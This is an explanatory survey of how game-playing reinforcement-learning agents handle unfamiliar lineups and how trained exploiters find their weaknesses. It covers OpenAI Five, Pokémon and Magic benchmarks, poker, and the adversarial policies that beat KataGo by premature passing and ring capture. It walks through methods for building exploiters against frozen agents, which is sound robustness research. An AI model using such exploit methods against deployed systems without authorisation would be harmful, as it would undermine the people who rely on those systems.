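The forecast was right, but one loss can't confirm the exact figure or show what was wrong with the lineup. Like OpenAI Five's other forecasts, the 2.9% assumes that the agent controls both teams. It could be low because the heroes were weak no matter who played them, or because OpenAI Five had never learned to use such a lineup well. The agent had trained with all of these heroes in random lineups, but few random lineups consist entirely of cores.

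Giving professional players the same two lineups would help separate these explanations. If the team with the audience's heroes lost nearly every game, the lineup would explain the loss, but if it won a fair share, the cause would be OpenAI Five's play. This would take many games, and OpenAI played only one.

Later that month OpenAI Five played two games at The International, Dota 2's annual championship, with lineups that a third party provided. It lost the first in about 51 minutes to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and the second in 45 minutes to a group of Chinese star players. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the agent kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. These lineups were therefore much better than the one the audience had picked.

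The opponents were also much stronger than those of 5 August, and OpenAI had changed an important rule. In the earlier games, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. At The International, each team shared one courier that could die, and OpenAI Five had trained under this rule for only six days. With the extra couriers, its heroes had constantly received healing items and could keep attacking, which led the agent to develop a high-pressure style. That style probably suits heroes who are strong early better than it suits five cores, so it may have made the audience's lineup worse.

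OpenAI did not think the courier rule had caused the losses at The International. It thought the agent needed more training and bug fixes, and that its remaining hand-written parts should be removed. The opponents' strength could also be enough to explain the losses, since OpenAI Five had already lost to Team Secret with heroes it drafted itself.

### Training on one team or sixty-four

VGC-Bench tests the effect of unfamiliar lineups more directly, because Angliss and colleagues vary the number of Pokémon teams an agent trains on and then assign the teams it must play. For the 2026 version, they trained agents on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams, with each larger set including all the teams in the smaller ones. They repeated the experiment with five seeds (separate training runs with different random numbers), each with a different selection of teams.

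The strongest agents first learned to copy human moves from over 700,000 recorded battles and then improved by reinforcement learning. For each number of teams, the researchers selected the training method that α-Rank placed first, which was self-play for 1, 4 and 64 teams and double oracle for 16. In double oracle, the agent trains against an equilibrium mixture of its past versions.

These agents then played each other in two tests. In the first, both sides used the one team that all the agents had trained on. In the second, both sides received random teams from a group of 72 that no agent had trained on. Each pair of agents played 1,000 games per test, split equally among the five seeds. The table gives the win rate of the agent that had trained on more teams.

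| Agents compared | On the shared team | On unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
| 4 teams against 1 | 30.1% | 59.5% |
| 16 teams against 1 | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| 64 teams against 1 | 30.2% | 66.9% |
| 16 teams against 4 | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| 64 teams against 4 | 32.8% | 57.8% |
| 64 teams against 16 | 35.6% | 56.4% |

In every comparison, the agent trained on fewer teams won when both agents played the shared team but lost when they played unseen ones. The 1-team agent beat the 64-team agent in 69.8% of games on the shared team, while the 64-team agent won 66.9% of games on unseen teams. The ranking of two agents can therefore reverse when they can't play their usual lineup.

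The margin of error is about three percentage points, which accounts for luck within the games but not differences between training runs. With only five runs, another five might give somewhat different figures. Still, all twelve results point the same way, and even the smallest difference from 50% is larger than the margin.

The size of the specialist's advantage is harder to determine. Given how often the 1-team agent beats the 4-team agent and the 4-team agent beats the 64-team agent, the Elo formula predicts that the 1-team agent will beat the 64-team agent 83% of the time. The measured rate is 13 points lower. So a single rating for skill with the shared team doesn't describe these agents well, and each win rate probably depends partly on how the two agents' styles interact.

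The second column shows that the 64-team agent plays the unseen teams better than the 1-team agent does, but both might play them badly. To find out, researchers could train a specialist on each unseen team and have it play against the 64-team agent, with both using that team.

The unseen teams also varied widely in how closely they resembled the training teams. Angliss and colleagues scored the similarity of the 72 teams to the training teams from 0 to 1, counting shared species and, for those species, shared moves, items, abilities and statistics. The average was slightly over 0.5. The lowest score in any seed was 0.22, but every seed included at least one team that scored about 0.95 and was almost a copy of a training team. The test shows that practice carries over to teams moderately similar to the training teams, but not how the agents would perform with a kind of team that nobody had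 used before.

In the 2025 version of the benchmark, training on more teams seemed to hurt performance more than it did in the 2026 results. An agent trained on one team won 92 of 100 games on that team against one trained on 30. But Angliss and colleagues used only four unseen teams and 100 games per comparison in the 2025 version, so the 2026 results are the better guide.

### Beating the agent on its own team

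An opponent trained to beat a specific agent can usually do so even when the agent plays its usual team. Angliss and colleagues trained such opponents, called exploiters, against the best agent from each set size, always on the team that all of these agents had practised with. Almost every exploiter eventually won about 100% of its games. The 1-team agent was noticeably harder to exploit than the others when the exploiter started as a random network, but that advantage largely disappeared when the exploiter started from the network that copied human moves.

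The 2026 paper concludes that training on more teams makes an agent more exploitable. The evidence for this is limited because nearly every exploiter wins nearly every game, so the test can't rank the agents. The one clear difference comes from exploiters that began with no knowledge of the game, and it compares the 1-team agent on its only team with agents that had divided their practice across several teams. The exploiters would also need to play on unseen teams to show which agent is more robust overall.

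The researchers also tested the 1-team agent, playing its own team again, against three people. They asked each person to try to exploit it over five consecutive games and to think for as long as they liked. The agent won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced player, one of the paper's authors. It also won against Aaron Traylor, a regional champion who has competed at several World Championships, though the paper doesn't give the score.

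Two wins in five games is consistent with a true win rate between about 5% and 85%. Angliss and colleagues call these tests "intentionally anecdotal" and ask for a more comprehensive evaluation before anyone draws stronger conclusions. It is also unclear which agent played. The 2025 version reports the scores against the intermediate and advanced players for an agent trained by fictitious play, but the 2026 version reports the same scores for one trained by self-play.

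The testers' comments are more informative than the scores. They found the agent strong at first but noticeably weaker in certain positions, and said that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. The 1-team agent used only this team during reinforcement learning, so a lack of practice with the lineup probably didn't cause these weaknesses.

### Why does breadth cost skill?

Both players in Pokémon can see the two teams before the battle, so a policy trained on many teams could in principle recognise the one it has and play it as a specialist would. The 64-team agent evidently hadn't learned to do this.

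The 64-team agent may have had too little practice with each team. The 2025 version of VGC-Bench lists a budget of about five million steps for a reinforcement-learning run. If the 2026 runs used the same budget, the 1-team agent trained on a single matchup for all five million steps, while the 64-team agent had about 1,200 steps for each of its 64 × 64 = 4,096 matchups. Battles usually last 5 to 20 turns, so that is about 60 to 250 battles per matchup. What the agent learns in one matchup will help in others, but probably not enough to make up for such a large difference. OpenAI met a similar problem when it tried to expand its pool to 25 heroes. Training the 64-team agent for much longer would test this explanation, but Angliss and colleagues report no such run.

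They suspect instead that, with many teams, the likely consequences of the agent's moves may be too complex for its network to represent. An agent that acts without searching needs a network that, in effect, already contains those consequences. If so, more training would help only up to a point, and the agent would need a larger network or a program that works out the consequences during the game.

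The best evidence on larger networks comes from Metamon, a system for one-on-one Pokémon battles. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained networks of up to 200 million parameters to play without search. The training data came from about 475,000 human battles and included all the teams those players used. One network learned 16 sets of rules at once. The best version had an estimated 64% to 80% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent on Pokémon Showdown's ladder, depending on the generation of the game. A large network can therefore play many teams at a good human level.

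But network size was not the only thing that mattered. Grigsby and colleagues found a clearer benefit from larger networks when the networks copied human moves than when they learned by reinforcement learning. Later versions of Metamon give another reason to doubt that network size is the main limit. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists estimated win rates against people for several versions. A version with 57 million parameters reached 50% in the ninth-generation game, and a later one of the same size reached 64%. In the first-generation game, that later version reached 80%, three points more than an older version with 200 million parameters. The newer versions had both more data and better training methods, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two, but it shows that an agent can improve a lot without a bigger network.

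The kind of training data also matters. Grigsby and colleagues wanted to add self-play battles to the human ones, but Metamon has to infer the opponent's hidden team from what it has seen so far. If the added battles used realistic teams in the wrong proportions, the network could form false expectations about human opponents. They therefore generated strange and varied teams, which the network could distinguish from normal ones early in a battle. In one comparison, they continued training a version on battles against recent copies of itself, using realistic teams. It became much better at beating its earlier self but improved inconsistently against people. The researchers went back to varied teams and opponents, and the version they eventually trained on that data was their best by every measure. They also changed the learning method for that version, so the improvement can't be attributed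 to variety alone.

Even after training on a wider range of teams, the best Metamon agents sometimes made nonsensical moves in long battles, particularly when the opponent had a rare team or an uncommon strategy.

Search could help because the agent can calculate what a move does with the teams in front of it, even if it seldom saw them in training. PokaiTrainer learned from self-play with 663 teams, using a network of only 5.4 million parameters. For comparison, Yu trained a policy by the VGC-Bench method. After one round of self-play, PokaiTrainer's network with search beat that policy 73–27. Even a simple program that looks one turn ahead and counts material won 60.5% of its games against the policy.

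These results show that search makes an agent stronger across a range of teams, but Yu did not train a one-team specialist with the same search. A specialist might benefit just as much, and an agent trained on many teams would then still be weaker than the specialist. Learning also contributes a lot. A network that had only copied human moves won 19.5% of its games against the fully trained version when both used the same search.

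Yu's tests against people provide little evidence about assigned teams. On the ladder, PokaiTrainer played teams Yu had selected. It also played 83 private challenges, 52 of which used the challengers' own teams, and won 64% of the games overall. Without separate results for those 52, we cannot tell whether the teams made a difference.

### Facing a field of different teams

In the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, entrants could choose their own agent's team but not the teams it faced. Karten and colleagues describe the range of possible teams as a substantial generalisation problem, and they provided more than 200,000 teams, reconstructed from human battles, for training and testing.

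The competition used one-against-one battles from the first and ninth generations of Pokémon. In the first generation, players see an opponent's creatures only as they appear in battle, while in the ninth they see the opposing species beforehand but not their moves or items. Entrants played about 35,000 qualifying battles over two weeks, against each other and against agents run by the organisers. Eight entries in each generation then advanced to a knockout tournament of first-to-50-wins matches.

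PA-Agent won the first-generation tournament, beating 4thLesson 50–28 in the final. Its developers started from Metamon and chose teams separately, testing candidates against more than 50 lineups and keeping those that won over 60% of their games. The competition gave entrants good reason to find a team that suited their agent, but such a team can hide the agent's weaknesses with other teams. PA-Agent's success is therefore hard to compare with the VGC-Bench results.

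FoulPlay won the ninth-generation tournament, beating Team Q 50–14 in the final. It uses Monte Carlo tree search with a hand-written evaluation of positions. Since it can't see the opponent's full team, it starts with commonly used sets of moves and items and eliminates possibilities as the battle goes on, for example by using the damage from an attack to narrow down a creature's statistics. It then searches several likely versions of the opposing team. This lets it respond to a new combination of creatures without having practised against it, as long as each creature has a fairly common setup.

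Search did less well in the first generation, where FoulPlay qualified only in eighth place. Grigsby and colleagues had found the same pattern in their own tests, where Metamon beat FoulPlay in the first two generations and drew with it in the third and fourth. Battles in the early generations last longer, so more of a move's consequences come after the point where the search stops. Whether search or a trained network copes better with varied teams therefore seems to depend on the game.

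Team Q's training gives a small example of the effect of familiar teams. The developers tested every version of their agent on one set of teams but trained the early versions on another. When they continued training on the test teams, the agent's win rate jumped to about 80%. Extra training of any kind might have helped, but the jump is consistent with the VGC-Bench results. Because the agent had trained on the test teams, the final figure no longer measures play with unfamiliar ones.

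Thirteen of the 16 qualifying places went to entries that built on the organisers' reinforcement-learning agents. No agent that relied purely on a language model was among the top performers, although such models are trained on a lot of text about Pokémon teams. These agents often ran short of time and either switched to simpler methods or lost on the clock, so the rankings can't show how well a language model would handle an unfamiliar team without a time limit.

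### Some decks are harder to play

An agent can do badly with an assigned lineup even when it has trained only with that lineup. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (2026), da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues tested this problem in a simplified version of Magic: The Gathering with 56 different cards and five decks based on tournament decks. They trained agents with each deck against fixed opponents.

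One agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The other, called CGFA-PPO, also estimated how each move affected six features of the position, such as the difference in life totals and the strength of the creatures on the board. It used these estimates to assess which moves had helped.

| Deck | General plan | PPO | CGFA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mono-Red Aggro | attack quickly | 67.8% | 70.6% |
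| Boros Convoke | fill the board with creatures | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Dimir Midrange | mix of attack and defence | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Azorius Control | stop the opponent's plans and win late | 20.6% | 25.6% |
| Domain Ramp | build up mana for expensive cards | 20.6% | 12.2% |

The deck affected the win rate far more than the agent did. PPO's win rate ranged from 20.6% to 67.8% across decks, whereas the two agents never differed by more than 8.4 points with the same deck. Someone who tested either agent only with Mono-Red Aggro would greatly overestimate how well it plays Magic.

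People bring decks like Azorius Control and Domain Ramp to tournaments, which suggests that skilled players can win more often with them than the low win rates here indicate, though the decks may also be weak against the chosen opponents. Their best moves may not help until many turns later, which makes it harder for an agent to learn which moves were good. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues think the slower decks remain difficult with the amount of training they used. Their hand-written players were weak with both decks too. The simulator's turn limit may add to the problem, since the researchers note that longer limits can favour slower decks.

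All these figures are provisional. They come from two training runs per agent and deck and 30 test games against each opponent, whereas the full plan calls for seven runs and 300 games. The 95% interval for PPO with Boros Convoke, for instance, runs from 31.1% to 81.7%. The paper reports very small p-values for the difference between the two agents with three of the decks, but treats them as exploratory because two runs can't show how much an agent's strength varies from one run to the next. The gap between the fastest and slowest decks is large enough to take seriously, but the data are too limited to rank the two agents.

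The same benchmark also tests agents against unfamiliar opponents. An agent trains against four opposing decks and then plays a fifth, and each deck is left out in turn. PPO's win rate rose from 76.1% against the opponents it had trained on to 80.8% against the new ones, and CGFA-PPO's rose from 72.6% to 76.8%. The researchers attribute the increase to the left-out opponents being easier to beat, so the test can't be used to measure how much the agents lost by not having practised against them. VGC-Bench avoids this problem by giving both agents the same unseen teams, so an easy or difficult set affects both.

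## How is an opponent found that beats one particular agent?

An unfamiliar opponent can be easy to beat, as the left-out decks were in the Magic benchmark. To learn how badly an agent can lose, researchers have to search for an opponent that beats it. They usually train an exploiter, which is rewarded for beating a frozen copy of the agent whose network no longer changes. They then test the trained exploiter in new games and report how many it wins.

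The frozen agent in effect becomes part of the exploiter's environment. Suppose the exploiter takes action a in situation s and the agent takes action b. Write P(s′ | s, a, b) for the chance that the game then moves to situation s′, and π(b | s) for the probability that the frozen agent chooses b. The exploiter's chance of reaching s′ is

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions b. Nothing on the right-hand side changes during training, so ordinary training methods work. In self-play, by contrast, the opponent changes along with the agent, and a weakness can survive if neither copy ever makes the moves that would expose it.

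If a game has no draws and each side wins half the time at equilibrium, an agent that loses 90% of its games to an exploiter wins only 10% instead of 50%, so its shortfall is at least 40 percentage points.

### Robots that win without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) applied this procedure to simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker to reach a finish line. The exploiter, playing as the blocker, fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. It still won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the original blocker trained by self-play.

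Each exploiter trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the 680 million or more that the original robots had needed. It could observe what its opponent did but had no access to the opponent's network.

To find out how the exploiter, a blocker on the floor, could stop a runner, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the exploiter. Against the ordinary blocker, the same change raised the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. The exploiter had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

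A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of its games against the runner, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat it. In a penalty shootout between two robots, however, such opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so part of the exploiter's success there may not come from anything it learned.

In sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses at once, the exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one of its three opponents fell over while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the exploiter won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary wrestler did. The attack also worked less well on four-legged robots, which have fewer joints. Gleave and colleagues think an exploiter has more ways to confuse its opponent when it controls more of what the opponent observes.

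### How much can an exploiter miss?

An exploiter's win rate is only a lower bound on how badly an agent can be beaten. In small games, researchers can also calculate the exact best response and measure how far the exploiter falls short of it. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters that combine a neural network with tree search. The exploiter can't see the opponent's cards, so the search uses the opponent's policy to infer from its bets which cards it probably holds, and to predict its next moves.

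The researchers tested this method against three very simple strategies in a reduced form of two-player poker. They compared it with local best response, the test that looks one action ahead. The table gives the winnings in big blinds, added over both seats.

| Opponent's strategy | Trained exploiter | Local best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
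| Always call | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Random actions | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Local best response assumes that the opponent will always call from then on, so it does almost perfectly against the player who always calls. Against the random player it misses over a third of the possible winnings, because winning them takes planning several actions ahead. The trained exploiter wins nearly all of the possible amount against the random player but misses almost a third against the caller. Both figures are lower bounds, so a researcher can run both tests and keep the higher one, which in this table is always within about 1% of the exact value.

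In a large game, there is no exact answer to compare with, so a failure to find a winning opponent is hard to interpret. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess agent and saved copies of it along the way. Their exploiter learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training updates but not those from 100,000 updates or later. The later copies were still far from perfect, since even with its search, the agent could not beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, above its fifth difficulty level.

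Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter failed because it started from a random network and never won a game, so it had no signal to show which moves were better. They suggest first training it on games the agents play against themselves. Angliss and colleagues gave some of their Pokémon exploiters a similar head start.

Access to the agent's network can also help, because the exploiter can look ahead using the agent's real tendencies instead of guessing them. But the search takes a lot of computation. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI processors for a day. Even in the miniature game Leduc poker, training an exploiter took 150 seconds, while an exact best response takes 30 millionths of a second to calculate, so the method makes sense only where the exact calculation isn't feasible.

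In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) mainly studied a reduced version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Each player gets three hidden digits from 1 to 3, and the players bid on how often a digit occurs across all hands. They trained an agent called Solly by self-play, then trained exploiters against copies of it saved at different stages. In the three-player game, each exploiter faced two copies of Solly. Exploiters earned about 1 unit a round against a very early version and about 0.25 against later ones, compared with the 2 units a round they would have earned by winning every round with a correct bid.

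Solly therefore became harder to exploit by this method. The exploiters all used the same learning algorithm and trained for a million steps, and Dewey and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal exploiter might do better. An exploiter whose network had layers four times as large earned no more, so network size probably wasn't limiting the exploiters.

In the two-player game, the exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands, more than luck would explain. Elite human players won 52% of 100 hands, but 100 hands are too few to tell whether they or Solly played better. A weakness of a few percentage points is easy to miss in matches against people, who can't play thousands of hands.

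### Copying ByteRL, then beating it

Haluška and Schmid gave their exploiter a starting point by training it to copy the agent it was supposed to beat. They recorded 125,000 games of Legends of Code and Magic in which that agent, ByteRL, which had learned deck building and battle together, played both sides. They then trained a network on about 3.5 million decisions from these games to make the same choices in battle. ByteRL's weights were available online, but the researchers wanted a method that would also work without them.

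The best copy won 42.4% of 1,000 games against ByteRL, although its network was small and, unlike ByteRL's, had no memory of earlier turns. Leaving passes out of the training data raised the win rate by almost seven percentage points. The game adds a pass automatically when a player has nothing else to do, and passes made up about a quarter of the recorded decisions.

The researchers then continued training the copy by reinforcement learning against the frozen ByteRL. They limited each experiment to a fixed number of card pools instead of using a new pool for every match. For comparison, they also trained exploiters that started from random networks. As before, ByteRL drafted both decks, so the experiments tested only its play.

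| Card pools | Started from the copy | Started from a random network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90.4% | 81.2% |
| 64 | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| 128 | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| 256 | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| 512 | 73.4% | 53.3% |
| 1,024 | 54.2% | 41.8% |

Each win rate is an average over five training runs with 100 test games each, so the margin of error is up to about four percentage points. The 54.2% on 1,024 pools is therefore barely distinguishable from 50%. With 1,024 pools, the exploiter that started from a random network stayed below the 42.4% that copying alone had achieved.

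The decline down the table partly reflects the training budget. A run ended after 1,000 rounds of training, or earlier if the exploiter's recent win rate passed 75%. The exploiter could practise each pool often when there were 32, but much less when there were 1,024. With 32 pools, it might have improved further if the run had continued.

The exploiters also played their test games with pools they had practised on, while ByteRL had trained to handle any pool. The exploiter that scored 90.4% was therefore a specialist, like the Pokémon agent that had trained on a single team. No single exploiter beat ByteRL across the full game in these experiments.

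Still, the full game would generate pools like these 32. A perfect opponent would play each pool at least as well as the specialist did, and it should do about as well on other pools. ByteRL's true exploitability in the full game is therefore probably large, though it is unclear how much training a single network would need to exploit it.

### Searching with KataGo's own network

ByteRL chooses its moves without search, which might make it easier to exploit than a program that looks far ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, which does search and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

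KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses both. Its strength depends on the number of visits, which are the search steps it makes before each move. KataGo is about as good as a top-100 European player without search, and much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits.

The exploiter uses tree search too, but the usual kind would mislead it. When an agent plays itself, its own network can predict both sides' moves. An exploiter that did the same would prepare for an opponent that plays like the exploiter. Wang and colleagues therefore changed how the search moves down the tree:

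- At positions where the exploiter is to move, it chooses what to explore in the usual way, guided by its own network.
- At positions where KataGo is to move, the program asks KataGo's network how likely each move is and draws one at random with those probabilities.

Unlike minimax, this search assumes a bad reply whenever KataGo's network makes that reply likely. The researchers needed to run the network on any position they chose, which anyone can do with an open-source program, but they did not need to look at the network's weights.

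The predictions leave out KataGo's search, so they describe a weaker player than the exploiter may face. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes, and the researchers trained with the version that leaves the search out.

The exploiter learned only from its own turns in games against KataGo, because learning from KataGo's turns too would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It started from a random network and, like the chess exploiter, was likely to lose nearly every game at first. But the researchers used KataGo's training method, which also trains the network to predict things besides who wins, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game. Lost games are as useful as won games for learning to make these predictions.

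The researchers also used a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. KataGo's developers publish saved versions from its whole training history. The exploiter began against an old version that played without search, and it moved on to a later version each time it won often enough. Once it could beat the newest version, the researchers gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

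### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first successful exploiter won 99.9% of its games against the newest KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The exploiter won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then remove "dead" stones, which could not escape capture if play continued. Computer programs usually play by the Tromp–Taylor rules, which treat every stone on the board as alive. The exploiter secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, which a person would have regarded as KataGo's territory. Because of those stones, KataGo got no points for that territory. When KataGo passed, the exploiter passed too, and the game ended with the exploiter ahead.

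KataGo had trained under the Tromp–Taylor rules and was using them in these games, so the result is more than a technicality, even though a human referee would have given KataGo the game. An exploiter trained by Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their own Go agent. In their example, the agent's network predicted a certain win in a position where passing would lose. The search rarely explored passing until the very end, so it had little chance to correct the mistake.

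KataGo needs only a little search to resist the passing attack. With eight visits per move, it cut the exploiter's win rate to 15%, but the version of the exploiter that simulated KataGo's search still won 88% of its games.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training against this protected version, the new exploiter used a completely different method. Training it took about 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

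The new exploiter leads KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, and then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game. It often collapses only one move before the capture, when the group is already lost. This method also works against KataGo without the extra rule about passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
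|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The exploiter used 600 visits a move. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, but it is still clearly above half. Ten million visits take KataGo over an hour a move on a powerful home computer, so search lowers the risk but is not a practical defence. The weakness probably persists because the search relies on the same network that misevaluates the ring. The search can correct the mistake only when it reaches the capture or a position that the network evaluates correctly.

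Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues, in a later version of their work, won 90% of games against their own Go agent when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. That agent was weaker than KataGo, but both teams found that search makes a Go agent harder to exploit without making it safe.

### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

A high win rate does not by itself show that an agent has a specific weakness, because a stronger player would also win most games. For example, after finishing OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch by self-play. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five after training with about 20% as much computing power. That win rate is as valid a lower bound on OpenAI Five's exploitability as an exploiter's would be, but Rerun had not trained to beat OpenAI Five in particular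 and was probably just better at Dota 2.

To rule out this explanation, Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle in which players beat which. Their exploiters beat KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals, but even amateurs beat the exploiters. The exploiters are therefore poor Go players with a method that works against KataGo.

The exploiter trained only against KataGo, so training didn't reward it for learning to answer the ordinary good moves that an amateur would play. A reckless move also didn't hurt its results if KataGo never took advantage of it. Looking further ahead doesn't help the exploiter much. It did best with 128 to 600 visits a move, and more visits seemed to make it slightly worse.

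Self-play would probably have removed a weakness that was easy to find, because one copy of KataGo would have used it against the other until both learned to avoid it. A weakness can last if reaching it takes a long series of otherwise bad moves. A copy that starts such a series usually loses, so training makes those moves less likely.

The researchers also compared the network's internal activity on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity was much the same through the 25th layer, but a few parts of the network responded very differently in the 26th. This shows roughly where the network treats rings as special, but not why it misjudges them.

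Some of KataGo's weaknesses were specific to particular versions. An exploiter that beat an early version did not do well against later ones, and a late exploiter beat both the newest version and a middle version but not the early one. Testing one version may therefore give little information about how robust the next one is.

### Other Go programs and human players

Without any further training, the ring exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but the exploiter was searching as if its opponent were KataGo, so it often expected the wrong replies. A player that loses to amateurs would normally have almost no chance against either program. ELF OpenGo, for example, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

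The method transferred much more successfully when people used it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the study's authors, learned it from records of the exploiter's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone outside the team ran on an online server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat any person or program. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move.

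Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai with the same method. An exploiter can only repeat what it learned against KataGo, but a person who understands the plan can adapt it when another program replies differently. An attacker could also develop a method against an open-source program and then use it on one whose network is private.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of these users had exploited these weaknesses before the study. A trained exploiter found the attack, and people could easily carry it out once they had seen it.

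### Human teams against OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, human players searched for ways to beat the agent. OpenAI knew that its earlier one-on-one program had been exploitable and wanted to find out whether OpenAI Five was too. When OpenAI announced the agent's victory over OG in April 2019, it invited the public to play against it online for four days, in an event called Arena.

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams. However, in 3,140 of its 7,215 wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes directly after a bad draft. Most of these teams were presumably losing, although a few may have had technical problems. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 99.0%.

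The best team's record is better evidence of exploitability than the average win rate. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten of the 42 games that humans won, and only three other teams won three in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes those ten wins as a single streak. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had probably found a strategy that worked against the bot.

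Dota 2's map has three lanes, along which computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base. According to ONE Esports, the team spread out along the lanes to attack buildings, avoided fights between whole teams, and killed OpenAI Five's creeps before they could get near the team's base. Buildings are much harder to damage when none of the attacker's creeps are nearby, so this made it difficult for OpenAI Five to break through.

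The players also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to attack buildings and escape. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had cleared a way to the Ancient, the building whose loss ends the game, OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

This plan avoided large group battles, which OpenAI Five did best and, according to Berner and colleagues, relied on heavily. Its opponent in self-play relied on them too, so it may rarely have met a team that refused to fight. The team could win without outplaying the agent in a battle, just as the ring exploiter could win without playing good Go.

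The winning players were also very good. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that 115 people beat the agent in competitive games, with an average rating of 6,500. OpenAI puts a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. The first team to win, after 459 games, was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. But skill alone probably doesn't explain ten straight wins, since the world champions had just lost both of their games.

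According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning, so every team faced the same opponent and could repeat whatever had worked. Players also discussed the agent's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, which let later teams build on what earlier ones had found.

The search was still short. Teams played between two and three games on average. GamesBeat reports that people played a total of 10.7 years of game time against OpenAI Five, which had trained on about 250 years of games a day, so the whole event amounted to about an hour of its training. People need far fewer games than a learning program to come up with a plan, but four days were not enough to show how many other plans would have worked.

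Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that hand-written game programs suffer from. This is consistent with the record, in which only 29 of 3,193 teams won a game. But the team with ten wins had a plan it could repeat, and a strong opponent can rely on a weakness that isn't easy to exploit. Brockman also said that OpenAI Five could still learn to deal with invisibility, but that its remaining hand-written parts would stay a handicap however long it trained.

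## Can training remove these weaknesses?

Greg Brockman thought OpenAI Five could still learn to deal with invisibility. But more of the same training may not be enough, because self-play may never produce the lineup or opponent that exposes a weakness. Some researchers have therefore varied the lineups or opponents in training, and others have trained agents on attacks that an exploiter had already found.

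### Learning forty heroes in stages

With 40 heroes, random games almost never repeat the same matchup, so an agent that trains on random lineups from the start has to learn every hero in ever-changing company. OpenAI's agent learned too slowly even with 25 heroes. The Honor of Kings agent in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* learned its 40 heroes through a curriculum with three phases:

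1. Specialists. The researchers divided the heroes into four groups of ten and split each group into two teams of five that were about evenly matched in human games. For each group, a separate network with 9 million parameters played that single matchup against itself until its Elo rating levelled off, after about 72 hours.
2. Distillation. A larger network with 17 million parameters, the student, played the same four matchups. In every situation it reached, training moved its action probabilities and its estimates of the result towards those of the specialist for that matchup. This took 48 hours.
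3. Random lineups. The student went on to ordinary self-play with lineups drawn at random from all 40 heroes, for another 144 hours.

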